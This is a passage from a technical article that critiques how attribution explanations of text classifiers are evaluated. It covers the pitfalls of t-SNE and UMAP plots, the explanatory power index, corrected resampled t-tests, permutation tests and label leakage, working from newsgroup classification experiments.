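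$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2+C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The second factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The affinities and the widths set by the perplexity stay the same, so t-SNE solves the same problem. It depends only on differences between squared distances, and 109 and 101 differ by the same amount as 9 and 1. The order of each post's neighbours also stays the same, so a vote among the nearest neighbours would not detect the change either.

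Adding a constant of 100 to every squared distance is equivalent to giving each post a new axis of its own and moving it about 7.07 units along that axis. Any two posts then differ on two extra axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Independent noise in a large number of dimensions has nearly the same effect, so Bergam and colleagues grant that the property can be useful. If the extra distance is noise, a plot that ignores it helps the reader find the groups underneath, although it doesn't show how much noise there was.

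They proved that for any dataset and any factor between 0 and 1, there is another dataset whose silhouette score is the original's multiplied by that factor and whose possible t-SNE plots are identical. They also built one for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. Its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's, although its clusters were much weaker.

This also applies to document vectors, which all have length 1. t-SNE ignores the overall scale of the data, so we can shrink both datasets in the example until posts of different classes are at right angles. After this scaling, two posts of the same class in the original data have a cosine similarity of 0.89, so they point in nearly the same direction. In the altered data, their similarity is 0.07, barely more than for two posts of different classes.

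An exact impostor for $n$ points needs $n-1$ dimensions, or 7,531 for the newsgroup test posts. The SVM's vectors have enough dimensions, but the neural network's 300-component vectors do not. In fewer dimensions the effect is approximate, but it persists. Bergam and colleagues reduced two artificial clusters with PCA before running t-SNE, which is common practice, and still got similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores. The change did affect UMAP's plots in their tests, but the plots of the blood cells and of the impostor still looked much alike.

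### Small changes, different plots

A projection plot can also show groups that don't exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, so there were no groups. They could make t-SNE draw very different plots by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1 percent. They proved that data this close to equal distances can produce any plot that t-SNE can produce. UMAP was similarly unstable. This matters because distances between high-dimensional vectors are often nearly equal.

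A single extra point can hide clusters in a t-SNE plot. In another experiment, the researchers drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters clearly. Then they added one point at the average position of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. In so many dimensions, random variation puts all the points far from each other, but the average is only about 70 percent as far from a typical point as the other points are. It therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data, and t-SNE pulls the other points toward it. Adding the point hardly changed a PCA plot of the same data.

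The researchers repeated this with language-model vectors of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics. Adding 220 such points, about 10 percent, could halve the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot. The researchers chose the positions deliberately, so real documents are unlikely to be this disruptive. But the experiment shows that a minority of documents can cause poor grouping in a t-SNE plot.

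Outliers cause the opposite problem, because t-SNE can hide them. When the same researchers added 1,100 outliers to the news articles, the clusters in the plot stayed intact, but a reader would not have noticed the outliers. Each vector's affinities must add up to 1, so t-SNE gives even an isolated vector some neighbours and places its dot near them. Bergam and colleagues proved that, for large datasets, the gap between one dot and all the others can't be more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest of the plot. In practice it was rarely more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the normal transactions, while PCA kept most of the frauds apart. For testers who want to find unusual posts, a PCA plot is the better place to start.

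Running UMAP or t-SNE several times is sensible, but it can miss errors that recur in every run. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, up to 1,000 times each. On some datasets, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. On others, the plots were very stable but wrong. For points from a single, smooth three-dimensional cloud, UMAP drew nearly the same dense and sparse patches every time, although the cloud had none. The patches came from chance variation in the sample, which was the same in every run.

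Their remedy is to add a little noise to the data before each run and then take the median position of every dot. Adding 1 or 5 percent noise reduced the false patches without much harm to plot quality. In *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024) study how a plot responds when one data point changes, which can help identify dots whose positions the reader should not trust.

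### Neighbours that don't fit on a page

A better algorithm could fix some of these faults, but not all. In 300 dimensions, a post can easily have twenty close neighbours that are not close to one another. On a page, at most five dots can lie within a given distance of a central dot and still be farther than that from one another. Some of the twenty neighbours must therefore be drawn too far from the post or too close to one another.

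Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) generalised this observation in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*. They represent a dataset as a network in which lines connect neighbours, and ask how many dimensions a picture needs to keep neighbours closer together than all other pairs, even if it otherwise distorts distances. For nearly all networks, and typically for those with pronounced clusters, that number has to grow with the logarithm of the number of points. Any method that always uses two or three dimensions will therefore misplace some neighbours once the dataset is large enough.

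The result concerns typical networks drawn at random, and documents are not random, so it doesn't measure how bad a particular plot is. If every post in a class were a neighbour of every other post in that class and of nothing else, two dimensions would be enough. For a given plot, testers can check what share of each post's nearest neighbours in the full space are still its nearest neighbours in the plot.

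Projection plots are likely to misplace posts that belong between two groups. De Bodt and colleagues point out that in plots of human genetic data, t-SNE and UMAP may place the child of parents from different continents inside one cluster instead of between two. A post about astronauts' health could likewise end up inside the space group or the medical group, which would make the two topics look more distinct than they are.

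### How researchers misread the plots

These problems are more serious because researchers often treat the plots as tests, rather than using them only to get ideas. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, analysed citation data for 21,249 papers outside computer science and closely read 71 of them, from biology, chemistry, physics and business. In 65 percent of the 71, the text compared several clusters in the plot. In the most common workflow, researchers already knew the groups, saw them separate in the plot, and took this as confirmation that their measurements could distinguish them. One physics paper did this for types of honey, using measurements from an electronic "tongue".

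Arras and colleagues use their newsgroup plots in much the same way, although they follow them up with a measurement in the full space.

Cashman and colleagues also found outright errors. Some papers treated the distance between two clusters in a t-SNE or UMAP plot as the distance between them in the data. Some gave meaning to the axes, or divided the plot into four quadrants and treated these as four clusters. Others ran statistical tests on the projected points instead of the original ones. Many used PCA to identify clusters, although the survey cites a comparison in which t-SNE and UMAP did this better. The papers often didn't report optional settings such as the perplexity. The researchers probably kept the default in most cases, but a reader can't rule out that they tried several values and published the most attractive plot.

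The survey's 71 papers are a small sample and include no text-classification research, but visualisation specialists report similar habits. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers to see how common such misuse is. They note that people frequently use t-SNE and UMAP to study how clusters relate to each other, even though the plots often distort the distances between clusters.

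### What the plots can still support

The plots are still useful. De Bodt and colleagues defend them as tools for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means. They also note that clustering algorithms receive less criticism, even though these algorithms also involve subjective choices and arguably distort the data more by forcing every point into a category. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly warns readers not to trust insights from UMAP without experimental validation. With the aeroplane images, for example, the clusters suggested that the network relied on the padding, and padding the images differently confirmed it.

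t-SNE has a mathematical guarantee as well. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues review, show that if the data consist of round, well-separated clusters, t-SNE will display them as separate clusters. So the method is reliable in one direction. Strong clusters of this kind produce a clustered plot, but a clustered plot can also come from weak ones. The guarantee needs strict conditions, however. Yang, Chen and Corander, whom Bergam and colleagues cite, found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning.

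PCA projects the data straight onto two axes, so it can shrink distances but never stretch them. If two groups of dots are 3 units apart in a PCA plot, the corresponding vectors are at least 3 units apart in the full space. The plot doesn't show how much the vectors also vary in the directions that PCA left out.

The variance figure supplies much of this missing information, as the earlier example with two classes shows. If both classes are large and of equal size, PCA draws two tight groups about 2.8 units apart, both for the original data and after the addition of 100. The PCA plot therefore looks almost the same in both cases, as does the t-SNE plot. But the axis between the groups accounts for 80 percent of the total variance in the original data and only about 4 percent in the altered data. A reader who sees the 4 percent knows that those groups are a small feature of a very noisy dataset.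 Arras and colleagues don't give the variance percentage when they discuss the newsgroup plots, which makes the clear-cut clusters harder to interpret.

### When the researchers optimise for the shape

A plot is also weak evidence for a method that was trained to produce the plot's shape. For example, in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) trained ModernBERT, a transformer, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from text based on patients' clinical records. Because attribution methods disagreed about the model's decisions, they trained a second network to merge the results of six methods into one explanation. The training favours explanations that are stable, concentrated on few features, and close to a weighted average of the six.

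One version of the framework has an additional goal. The researchers project the attribution scores into two dimensions with UMAP, which gives each point $i$ two coordinates, $u_{i1}$ and $u_{i2}$. They then add a penalty to the training:

$$\lambda_5\sum_i (u_{i1}-u_{i2})^2$$

The penalty is zero when the two coordinates of every point are equal, so it pushes all the points towards a diagonal line. The researchers then plotted the attributions with PCA to validate the constraint and found an approximately linear structure. They describe this as a coherent organisation that gives consistent patterns across patients.

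The PCA plot shows that the penalty worked, and using PCA as well as UMAP makes it a slightly more independent check. But the line is not evidence that the explanations are right. The penalty doesn't depend on which words the model relied on, so it would push wrong scores towards the diagonal as readily as correct ones. The line is also less impressive because the points started out on one. The framework runs UMAP separately on each feature, and each feature has only one score per patient. UMAP spread these points over a plane before the penalty pushed them back.

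The penalty also made the explanations less stable. Mamalakis and colleagues measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values mean greater stability. In the two-class task on the original patient group, the best version without the penalty scored about 1.6 for Alzheimer's patients and 1.0 for healthy people. With the penalty, both figures rose to about 5.4 or 5.5, but the explanations were concentrated on fewer features. Neither stability nor concentration shows whether those features influenced the diagnosis. To find out, the researchers would need to test something they did not train for, such as whether removing the highest-scoring words changes the model's output more than removing random ones.

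## Measuring class separation in the full space

A tester can check whether documents of the same class have similar summary vectors by computing a score from the distances between the vectors. This score uses all 300 components instead of the two in a plot. But there are several ways to reduce the distances to one number, and they can give completely contradictory results for the same vectors.

### The explanatory power index

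After plotting the newsgroup posts, Arras and colleagues measured their separation with the explanatory power index (EPI). It builds on kNN accuracy, the share of vectors whose class is correctly guessed by a vote of their k nearest neighbours. The procedure has five steps:

1. Explain the class the model predicted for each test post, and compute the post's summary vector.
2. Scale every vector to length 1.
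3. Split the posts at random into two halves. For each post in one half, find the k nearest posts in the other half by Euclidean distance, and let each of them cast one vote for its own newsgroup.
4. Record the share of posts for which the vote is correct. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the results, separately for each value of k.
5. Report the highest of these averages as the EPI.

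Suppose the five nearest neighbours of a sci.space post are, from nearest to farthest, one post from sci.med, three from sci.space and one from sci.electronics. With k = 5, sci.space gets three of the five votes, so the guess is correct. With k = 1, the guess is sci.med, which is wrong. In the experiment, each half had about 3,750 posts, or nearly 190 per newsgroup.

The researchers wanted a measure that could compare classifiers as well as attribution methods. Deleting high-scoring words can show which of two attribution methods works better on one classifier. But a deletion affects an SVM and a neural network differently, so their results aren't comparable. A vote among neighbours works the same way for both classifiers. By this standard, one model is more explainable than another if its word scores are more useful for a task such as sorting documents by topic.

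These are the EPIs for the best neural network (CNN2) and the SVM, with standard deviations over the ten splits:

| Weights | Word vectors, CNN2 | Best k | Bag of words, SVM | Best k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise LRP | 0.8076 ± 0.0041 | 10 | – | – |
| Element-wise SA | 0.7993 ± 0.0045 | 9 | – | – |
| Word-level LRP | 0.7847 ± 0.0043 | 8 | 0.7978 ± 0.0048 | 14 |
| Word-level SA | 0.7767 ± 0.0053 | 8 | 0.7837 ± 0.0047 | 17 |
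| TF-IDF | 0.6816 ± 0.0044 | 1 | 0.7592 ± 0.0039 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 0.6208 ± 0.0052 | 1 | 0.6669 ± 0.0061 | 1 |

Both attribution methods clearly beat the class-blind baselines, but the difference between LRP and SA is small. With element-wise weights, it is 0.83 percentage points, or about 31 of 3,750 posts. Switching from word-level to element-wise weights adds about 2.3 points for either method, and element-wise SA beats word-level LRP in all three networks. So the way the tester builds the vectors matters more here than the choice between LRP and SA.

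The comparison between classifiers also depends on the weighting. Arras and colleagues conclude that the neural network has more explanatory power than the SVM because its best result is about one point higher. But with word-level weights, the network scores 0.7847, below the SVM's 0.7978. Element-wise weighting isn't available for the SVM, since each word has only one component.

The TF-IDF baseline, which uses no attribution method, reaches 0.76 with a bag of words but only 0.68 with word vectors, probably because adding up hundreds of word vectors blurs the rare words that identify a topic. LRP improves on TF-IDF by 12.6 points for the network and by 3.9 points for the SVM. Most of this difference comes from the network's weaker baseline, so the larger gain isn't evidence that the network's explanations are better.

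The best EPI is about the same as the network's own accuracy of 80.19 percent. This may be partly due to label leakage, the influence of the predicted class on each vector. The choice of target also means that the EPI can penalise faithful explanations. If the network puts a medical post in sci.space, a faithful explanation of that mistake will tend to place the post among space posts, so its neighbours vote for the wrong group and the EPI goes down.

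### Are the differences larger than chance?

Arras and colleagues tested some of these differences for statistical significance. At the 0.05 level, element-wise LRP beat TF-IDF weighting of word vectors for all three networks, and the SVM's LRP vectors beat TF-IDF in the bag-of-words space. The best result for CNN2 beat the best result for the SVM only at the 0.10 level. The researchers don't report a test of LRP against SA.

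An ordinary t-test would treat the ten splits as ten independent experiments, which they are not. Every split divides the same 7,507 posts, and any two splits have about half of their scored posts in common. If LRP happens to suit these particular posts, it will do well in all ten splits. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, developed a correction for this, the corrected resampled t-test:

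$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)s_d^2}}$$

Here $\bar d$ is the average difference between the two methods over $J$ splits, and $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. In each split, $n_1$ is the number of documents used for training and $n_2$ the number used for testing. For kNN, the neighbours come from the training documents. The ordinary test has only $1/J$ in the brackets.

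The extra term comes from the correlation between splits. If the differences have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)$$

The sample variance $s_d^2$ underestimates $\sigma^2$ because correlated results lie closer together; on average it equals $(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. Dividing the variance of the mean over the $J$ splits by this value gives a factor of $1/J+\rho/(1-\rho)$. The splits don't provide a reliable estimate of $\rho$, so the test assumes that it equals the share of documents used for testing, $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$. The factor then becomes $1/J+n_2/n_1$. With two equal halves, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $n_2/n_1$ is 1.

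We can try this on element-wise LRP and SA for CNN2. The average difference is 0.8076 − 0.7993 = 0.0083. If we treat the two reported standard deviations as independent, the standard deviation of the difference is

$$s_d=\sqrt{0.0041^2+0.0045^2}\approx 0.0061$$

| | Factor | t |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 1/10 = 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Corrected test | 1/10 + 1 = 1.1 | 1.3 |

With ten splits, t must exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the 0.05 level in a two-sided test. LRP would therefore be significantly better under the ordinary test, but not under the corrected one. More splits would not help, because with 100 splits of the same documents and the same averages, the corrected t would rise only from 1.30 to 1.36, while the ordinary t would rise to 13.6.

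This calculation illustrates the correction but doesn't settle whether LRP beats SA. For that we would need the difference in accuracy between the methods on each split, which Arras and colleagues did not publish. If the two accuracies rose and fell together across splits, the differences would vary less than the calculation assumes, and a correlation of about 0.67 would be enough to make the corrected result significant.

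The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. The same rough calculation for the network against the SVM gives a t of about 1.5, but the researchers report a significant difference at the 0.10 level, which requires 1.83 in a two-sided test. Either they used a one-sided test, which requires only 1.38, or the accuracies of the two models rose and fell together.

Element-wise LRP also beat element-wise SA for the other two networks, by 1.2 and 1.0 points. This makes it more likely that the difference is real, but all three comparisons used the same posts, so they are not independent.

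The standard deviations in the results table also understate how much the EPI would vary with new posts. With an accuracy of 0.81 and 3,750 new posts each time, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.0064. Drawing half of a fixed collection of posts instead halves the variance, which lowers the standard deviation to about 0.0045, close to the reported 0.0041. The reported figure therefore mostly reflects which posts fell in the scored half of each split.

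### Choosing k

The best k in the experiment ranges from 6 to 17 for the attribution methods, but it is 1 for every class-blind baseline. With TF-IDF or equal weights, a post's nearest neighbour predicts its class better than a larger group does, so posts of the same class don't form a broad neighbourhood. They may have only a few close matches, for example because newsgroup replies often quote the message they answer. With LRP or SA weights, the wider neighbourhood also tends to belong to the right class.

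Reporting only the best k hides this difference. It also raises every method's score slightly, because the tester picks k on the same posts used to compute the score. It would be cleaner to choose k on one set of posts and report the accuracy on another. The bias is probably small here because the accuracies are averages over ten splits. Arras and colleagues also plotted accuracy against k, and element-wise LRP stayed above the baselines throughout, so its lead over them doesn't depend on the choice of k.

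A larger k can make a small class look less separated than it is. If k is 10 and a class has only four documents among the potential neighbours, it can get at most four of the ten votes, however well separated it is.

### Other measures, other answers

kNN accuracy depends only on which documents are nearest, so adding 100 to every squared distance, as in the earlier example, would leave it unchanged. The silhouette score does register the shrinking gap between the classes, but it works best when each class forms a single compact group.

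Suppose the vectors lay on a line. Fifty posts from sci.space are at −5, another fifty are at 5, and a hundred posts from sci.med are at 0. This could happen if the classifier recognised some space posts by words about rockets and others by words about astronomy. Common measures of separation give very different results for these 200 posts:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| kNN accuracy, k = 10 | 100% |
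| Silhouette score | about 0 for sci.space, 1 for sci.med |
| Spread within classes divided by distance between class centres | infinite, because both centres are at 0 |
| Best linear classifier | 75% |
| Share of posts in the majority class of their cluster | 75% with two clusters, 100% with three |

All of these results are correct. The posts form pure groups, but sci.space as a whole is not compact, and no single boundary separates it from sci.med. A tester who reports only one measure has to say which kind of separation matters.

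**Spread within and between classes.** Stammer, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Learning by Self-Explaining*, used a ratio of this kind on image classifiers. For each class they divided the average distance of its explanations from the class centre by the average distance between that centre and the others:

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\frac{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i d(z_i^c,\mu^c)}{\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j\neq c} d(\mu^j,\mu^c)}$$

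Here $C$ is the number of classes, $M$ the number of explanations per class, $z_i^c$ the position of an explanation and $\mu^c$ the centre of its class. Lower values mean better separation. The formula divides by $C$ although there are only $C-1$ other classes. This doubles the result for two classes but raises it by only 11 percent for ten. Stammer and colleagues therefore advise readers to look only at relative differences.

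A second network produces the positions by turning each explanation into a vector. It has the same design as the network under study, but the researchers trained it separately on the original images. The ratio therefore also depends on how this second network responds to explanations, which were not in its training data.

**Linear classifiers.** Stammer and colleagues also trained a ridge classifier, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, to recognise the class from the explanation, and tested it on unseen explanations. For an ordinary network that recognised 98.7 percent of handwritten digits, the ridge classifier identified the digit from an Input×Gradient map 12.3 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

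The maps may still contain information about the digit despite such a low figure. Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the image, so the digit's shape may remain in the map. But a linear classifier can't use that shape if the signs of the scores vary from one image to the next. kNN or a neural network might do better.

The researchers then trained the network differently. A second network, the critic, tried to classify the first network's explanations, and the first network learned to make this easier. Both measures improved enormously:

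| Images | Spread ratio, ordinary | Spread ratio, with critic | Ridge accuracy, ordinary | Ridge accuracy, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2.7 | 0.7 | 12.32% | 99.91% |
| Chest X-rays | 3.89 | 0.75 | 74.87% | 99.92% |
| Ten bird species | 0.0266 | 0.0024 | 100% | 100% |

In the bird results, which come from a different type of network, ridge accuracy was already at its maximum, so it couldn't increase as the classes moved further apart, whereas the ratio could.

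However, the first two improvements are close to what the researchers trained for. They weighted the critic's verdict at least 100 times as heavily as the original task, so good separation mainly shows that the training succeeded. The X-ray result is also suspicious because of label leakage. The researchers computed each explanation for the true label, so the explanations almost always revealed the right answer, even though the network itself classified only 63.4 percent of X-rays correctly as normal or abnormal.

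**Clustering.** A clustering algorithm can group the explanations without using the labels, and the tester then compares the groups with the classes. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) proposed that two inputs with the same predicted class should have explanations in the same cluster. It measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of distinct items in the two sets combined. If a class has ten members and its cluster contains nine of them and nothing else, the similarity is 9/10. If one outsider joins the cluster, the similarity falls to 9/11, or about 0.82.

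Honegger compares clusters with the predicted classes, whereas the EPI compares neighbours with the true ones. Honegger's test therefore doesn't penalise an attribution method for the model's mistakes, but it also can't show whether the model's categories are related to the real ones.

The result also depends on the clustering algorithm. Honegger prefers hierarchical clustering, which needs the distance between every pair of explanations. The study's larger dataset has 218,115 test cases, which would have required almost 24 billion distances. Honegger therefore used k-means, which assigns each explanation to the nearest of several centres and then updates the centres. The starting centres were the average explanation for each class. This saves time but gives the algorithm a strong hint about the grouping it is supposed to find.

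Kim and Seo (2017), in *Human Understandable Explanation Extraction for Black-box Classification Models Based on Matrix Factorization*, used LIME to explain classifiers of wines, skin diseases and network faults, then compressed the explanations and clustered them with k-means. Cluster purity, the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common class, was close to 1 for nearly all clusters. For the wines and skin diseases, a t-SNE plot of the same compressed explanations did not separate the classes clearly, so purity can reveal class separation that is hard to see in a plot.

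But high purity is easy to get, because purity tends to rise with the number of clusters and is always 1 if every document has its own cluster. Kim and Seo also took one category at a time and combined all the others into a single class. With six equally common diseases, even one cluster containing all the patients would have a purity of 5/6, or 0.83.

### Permutation tests

A permutation test shows what score a measure would give by chance. The tester shuffles the class labels among the documents, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

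$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. The test works for any measure of separation and requires no assumption about the shape of the classes. It also accounts for unequal class sizes, since shuffling doesn't change the size of each class.

Shuffling the class labels is too easy a test for an attribution method, because equal weights would pass it without explaining anything. They reach a kNN accuracy of 0.62 on the newsgroup posts, where guessing would get about 0.05.

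A more useful version shuffles the attribution scores among the words of each post, which changes only which word gets which score. If the original vectors separate the classes much better than the shuffled ones, the method put its high scores on words that distinguish the topics. TF-IDF would probably pass this test too, so passing it doesn't show that the model relied on those words.

Testers can also use permutation to compare two methods. They record for each post whether the neighbours' vote was correct with LRP and with SA, and then swap the two results at random. Only posts on which the methods disagree affect the outcome. Suppose LRP is ahead by 31 posts, as in the newsgroup experiment:

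| Only LRP correct | Only SA correct | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 60 | 0.015 |
| 216 | 185 | 0.13 |

The same lead in accuracy is much stronger evidence when the methods rarely disagree, so overall accuracies alone aren't enough to compare them. The p-values are approximate because posts share neighbours, so one unusual post can change the results of several others.

### How the labels and the data affect the score

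**Coarse and fine labels.** Arras and colleagues coloured their plots by top-level topic but computed the EPI for all twenty newsgroups, which made the measurement a harder test than the plot. Suppose a comp.graphics post has three neighbours from its own group, four from another computer group and three from a sports group. With twenty labels, the vote wrongly picks the other computer group, but if all computer groups share one label, it is correct by seven votes to three.

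Coarse labels usually raise kNN accuracy for this reason, but they can lower the silhouette score. For example, posts about space, medicine, electronics and cryptography would share one science class even though they may be far apart. Coarse labels also raise the chance level. Random guessing is right 5 percent of the time with twenty equally common groups. Five of those groups are about computers, so if they are merged, always guessing "computers" is right about 25 percent of the time.

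When one class is much larger than the rest, an overall score mostly describes that class. Honegger's study, for example, used sensor data from a hundred machines to predict whether a machine would keep running or have one of four types of failure. The "no failure" class was hundreds of times larger than any other. Honegger compared LIME with SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

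Overall, LIME looked better. For a classifier based on decision trees, k-means put 164 LIME explanations in the wrong cluster, against 316 SHAP explanations. But the Jaccard similarities for the separate classes tell a different story:

| Predicted class | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | 0.9998 | 0.9993 |
| Failure 1 | 0.9252 | 0.9296 |
| Failure 2 | 0.9270 | 0.9579 |
| Failure 3 | 0.9736 | 0.9929 |
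| Failure 4 | 0.9092 | 1.0000 |

SHAP did better than LIME for every type of failure, which is what an engineer would care about. If each class counts equally, SHAP averages 0.976 and LIME 0.947. Class imbalance doesn't affect the EPI on the newsgroup posts, which are evenly balanced, but testers with uneven classes should report results for each class.

Small samples limit how precisely accuracy can be measured. With an accuracy of 80 percent on 100 scored documents, the standard error is 4 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 8 points on either side. A difference as small as the one between LRP and SA would be undetectable. Small samples also limit permutation tests. Six documents in two classes of three allow only 20 ways of assigning the labels. Swapping the names of the two classes doesn't change the score, so at least two assignments always tie for the best result,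 and p can't fall below 0.1.

A linear classifier with 300 weights and a constant can generally divide any 301 vectors into any two classes, even randomly assigned ones. The SVM's summary vectors have far more components than there are test posts, so perfect separation of the posts used for training would not show that the classes differ. Only accuracy on new posts can show that, which is why Stammer and colleagues tested their ridge classifier on explanations it had not seen.

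Distances also become harder to interpret. In 300 dimensions, the distance between two vectors of length 1 that point in random directions is almost always within about 10 percent of 1.41. Summary vectors aren't random, but any variation unrelated to the class acts much like the constant added to every squared distance. It pushes the silhouette score towards zero, while kNN accuracy may stay high. Neither score is comparable between spaces with very different numbers of dimensions, which is another reason for caution about the EPIs of the network and the SVM.

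### Why better separation need not mean a better explanation

All these measures reward explanations that differ between classes, but a model may rely on the same evidence for several classes. The word "software" could help a classifier distinguish comp.graphics and comp.windows.x from sports or religion, but not from each other. A faithful explanation must credit the word in both groups, which makes the two groups' vectors more alike.

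Take a graphics post in which "software" contributed 3 to the class score and "polygon" contributed 1, and a windows post in which "software" contributed 3 and "cursor" 1. To keep the sums simple, suppose the vectors of the three words are at right angles and have length 1. We can then compare the correct scores with those of a method that gets them the wrong way round:

| | Score for "software" | Score for "polygon" or "cursor" | Cosine similarity of the two posts |
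|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong scores | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |

The wrong scores separate the two posts far better, so a tester who picked the attribution method with the highest separation would pick the one that gives inaccurate scores for what the classifier did.

Rewarding separation can also harm the model. In one experiment by Stammer and colleagues, each digit had its own colour in the training images but a random colour in the test images. The explanation maps showed which pixels mattered, but not whether they mattered for their colour or their position. The researchers gave the critic some images without the misleading link between colour and digit. A network trained with the critic's feedback classified only 46 percent of the test images correctly, against 87 percent for a network that had those extra images in its training data. The critic's feedback did improve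 accuracy on another dataset, where the misleading cue was a grey box in a corner and the maps could show it separately from the digit.

Honegger's framework has a version for models that predict a number, which doesn't use classes. For each input, it ranks all the others twice, once by their similarity to that input and once by the similarity of their explanations, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. In a test with 5,355 house prices, the average correlation was 0.70 for SHAP and 0.49 for LIME. Testers could do the same with documents, and shared evidence would no longer be a disadvantage. But the method assumes that similar inputs should have similar explanations, and a model may treat two nearly identical documents differently because of a single word.

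An attribution method could get a perfect separation score by returning one fixed explanation per class. Honegger's framework checks for this by requiring different inputs to have different explanations. LIME produced 22,163 duplicate explanations and SHAP produced 312 on a set of 218,115 machine records that contained no duplicates. Some duplicate explanations can be legitimate, since two inputs may differ only in features that the model ignores.

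## When separation comes from the class label rather than the evidence

Attribution scores depend on the target class, so a document's summary vector can encode that class even if the scores are useless as explanations. In the earlier example, changing only the target class gave the same three-word document two very different vectors. This label leakage can make both the plot and the separation score overstate the quality of the explanations.

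### A random pattern for every class

Suppose a classifier puts 80 percent of newsgroup posts in the right group. Each of the twenty groups is assigned a random list of 300 numbers, and each post's summary vector is the list for its predicted group. All posts that the classifier puts in sci.space then have the same summary vector, whatever words they contain.

These vectors contain no explanation, but they form twenty perfectly tight clusters. The clusters are also far apart, because random vectors of 300 numbers point in nearly unrelated directions. If we colour the dots by true group, about 80 percent of the dots in each cluster have the right colour.

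kNN accuracy looks just as good. A post's nearest neighbours all have the same predicted group as the post, and about 80 percent of them really belong to it. With one neighbour, the guess is usually right only if the classifier was right about both posts, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the time. With more neighbours, the vote nearly always picks the predicted group, so it is right whenever the classifier was right about the post itself:

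| k | Misclassified posts come evenly from the other 19 groups | Misclassified posts come from one other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 68% |
| 5 | 79% | 77% |
| 10 | 80% | 79% |

The newsgroup results of Arras and colleagues fit this pattern. With element-wise LRP, each of the three networks has an explanatory power index (EPI) within 0.7 percentage points of its accuracy, and the SVM's best EPI is within 0.4 points of its accuracy. The best k is between 6 and 17 for weights that depend on a class, but 1 for class-blind weights. Element-wise LRP is especially suspect because the signs in its vectors come from the gradient for the target class, not from the words.

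This inference from summary figures doesn't prove leakage. Faithful explanations could produce the same numbers, since they also tend to put misclassified posts among the wrong group. The best k could be larger because the weights removed irrelevant words and made the neighbourhoods less noisy.

Some of the figures are also evidence against pure leakage. With word-level LRP, the networks' EPIs are about two points below their accuracies, so those vectors can't be perfect clusters by predicted class. With element-wise LRP, the EPIs are slightly above the accuracies, which random patterns would not normally produce. Part of this excess may come from leaving the 25 nearly empty posts out of the EPI. Even if a network had misclassified all 25, that would explain only about 0.3 points. The other 0.3 or 0.4 points amount to roughly 20 to 30 posts, and picking the best k may account for some of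 those.

A more informative test would use only the 1,500 or so posts that the network misclassified. With random patterns, the vote would be wrong for nearly all of them. If the vote with LRP vectors were right for many of them, the vectors would contain evidence that the predicted class does not. But the overall EPI is so close to the network's accuracy that any such gains must be nearly cancelled by posts that the network got right and the neighbours got wrong.

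### True and predicted classes leak differently

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, proved three results about this problem. They call an attribution method class-dependent if its scores for the same input change with the target class. LRP and SA are class-dependent, although the researchers tested other methods. An explanation is the top $n$ percent of an input's features. $F(y\mid x)$ is the probability of label $y$ given the whole input, and $F(y\mid x_{\mathrm{top}_n})$ is its probability given only the values of the top features.

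**Explaining the true class can leak the label.** There are class-dependent methods $e(x,y)$ and datasets for which the selected features predict the true label better, on average, than the whole input does:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y\mid x_{\mathrm{top}_n(e(x,y))})\right]>\mathbb{E}\left[\log F(y\mid x)\right]$$

The proof uses an example with two features. The first, $x_1$, is a random number between 0 and 1, the second is always 0.5, and the probability of label 1 is their average. If $x_1$ is 0.2, label 1 has a probability of 0.35. The method may show only one feature. If the true label is 0, it shows $x_1$, which correctly gives label 0 a probability of 0.65. If the true label is 1, it shows the constant instead, which gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 rather than the correct 0.35. For this value of $x_1$, the average log-likelihood of the true label rises from −0.65 to −0.52, although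 the method has only removed information.

**Class-independent methods can't do this on average.** If the method sees only the input, the inequality never holds:

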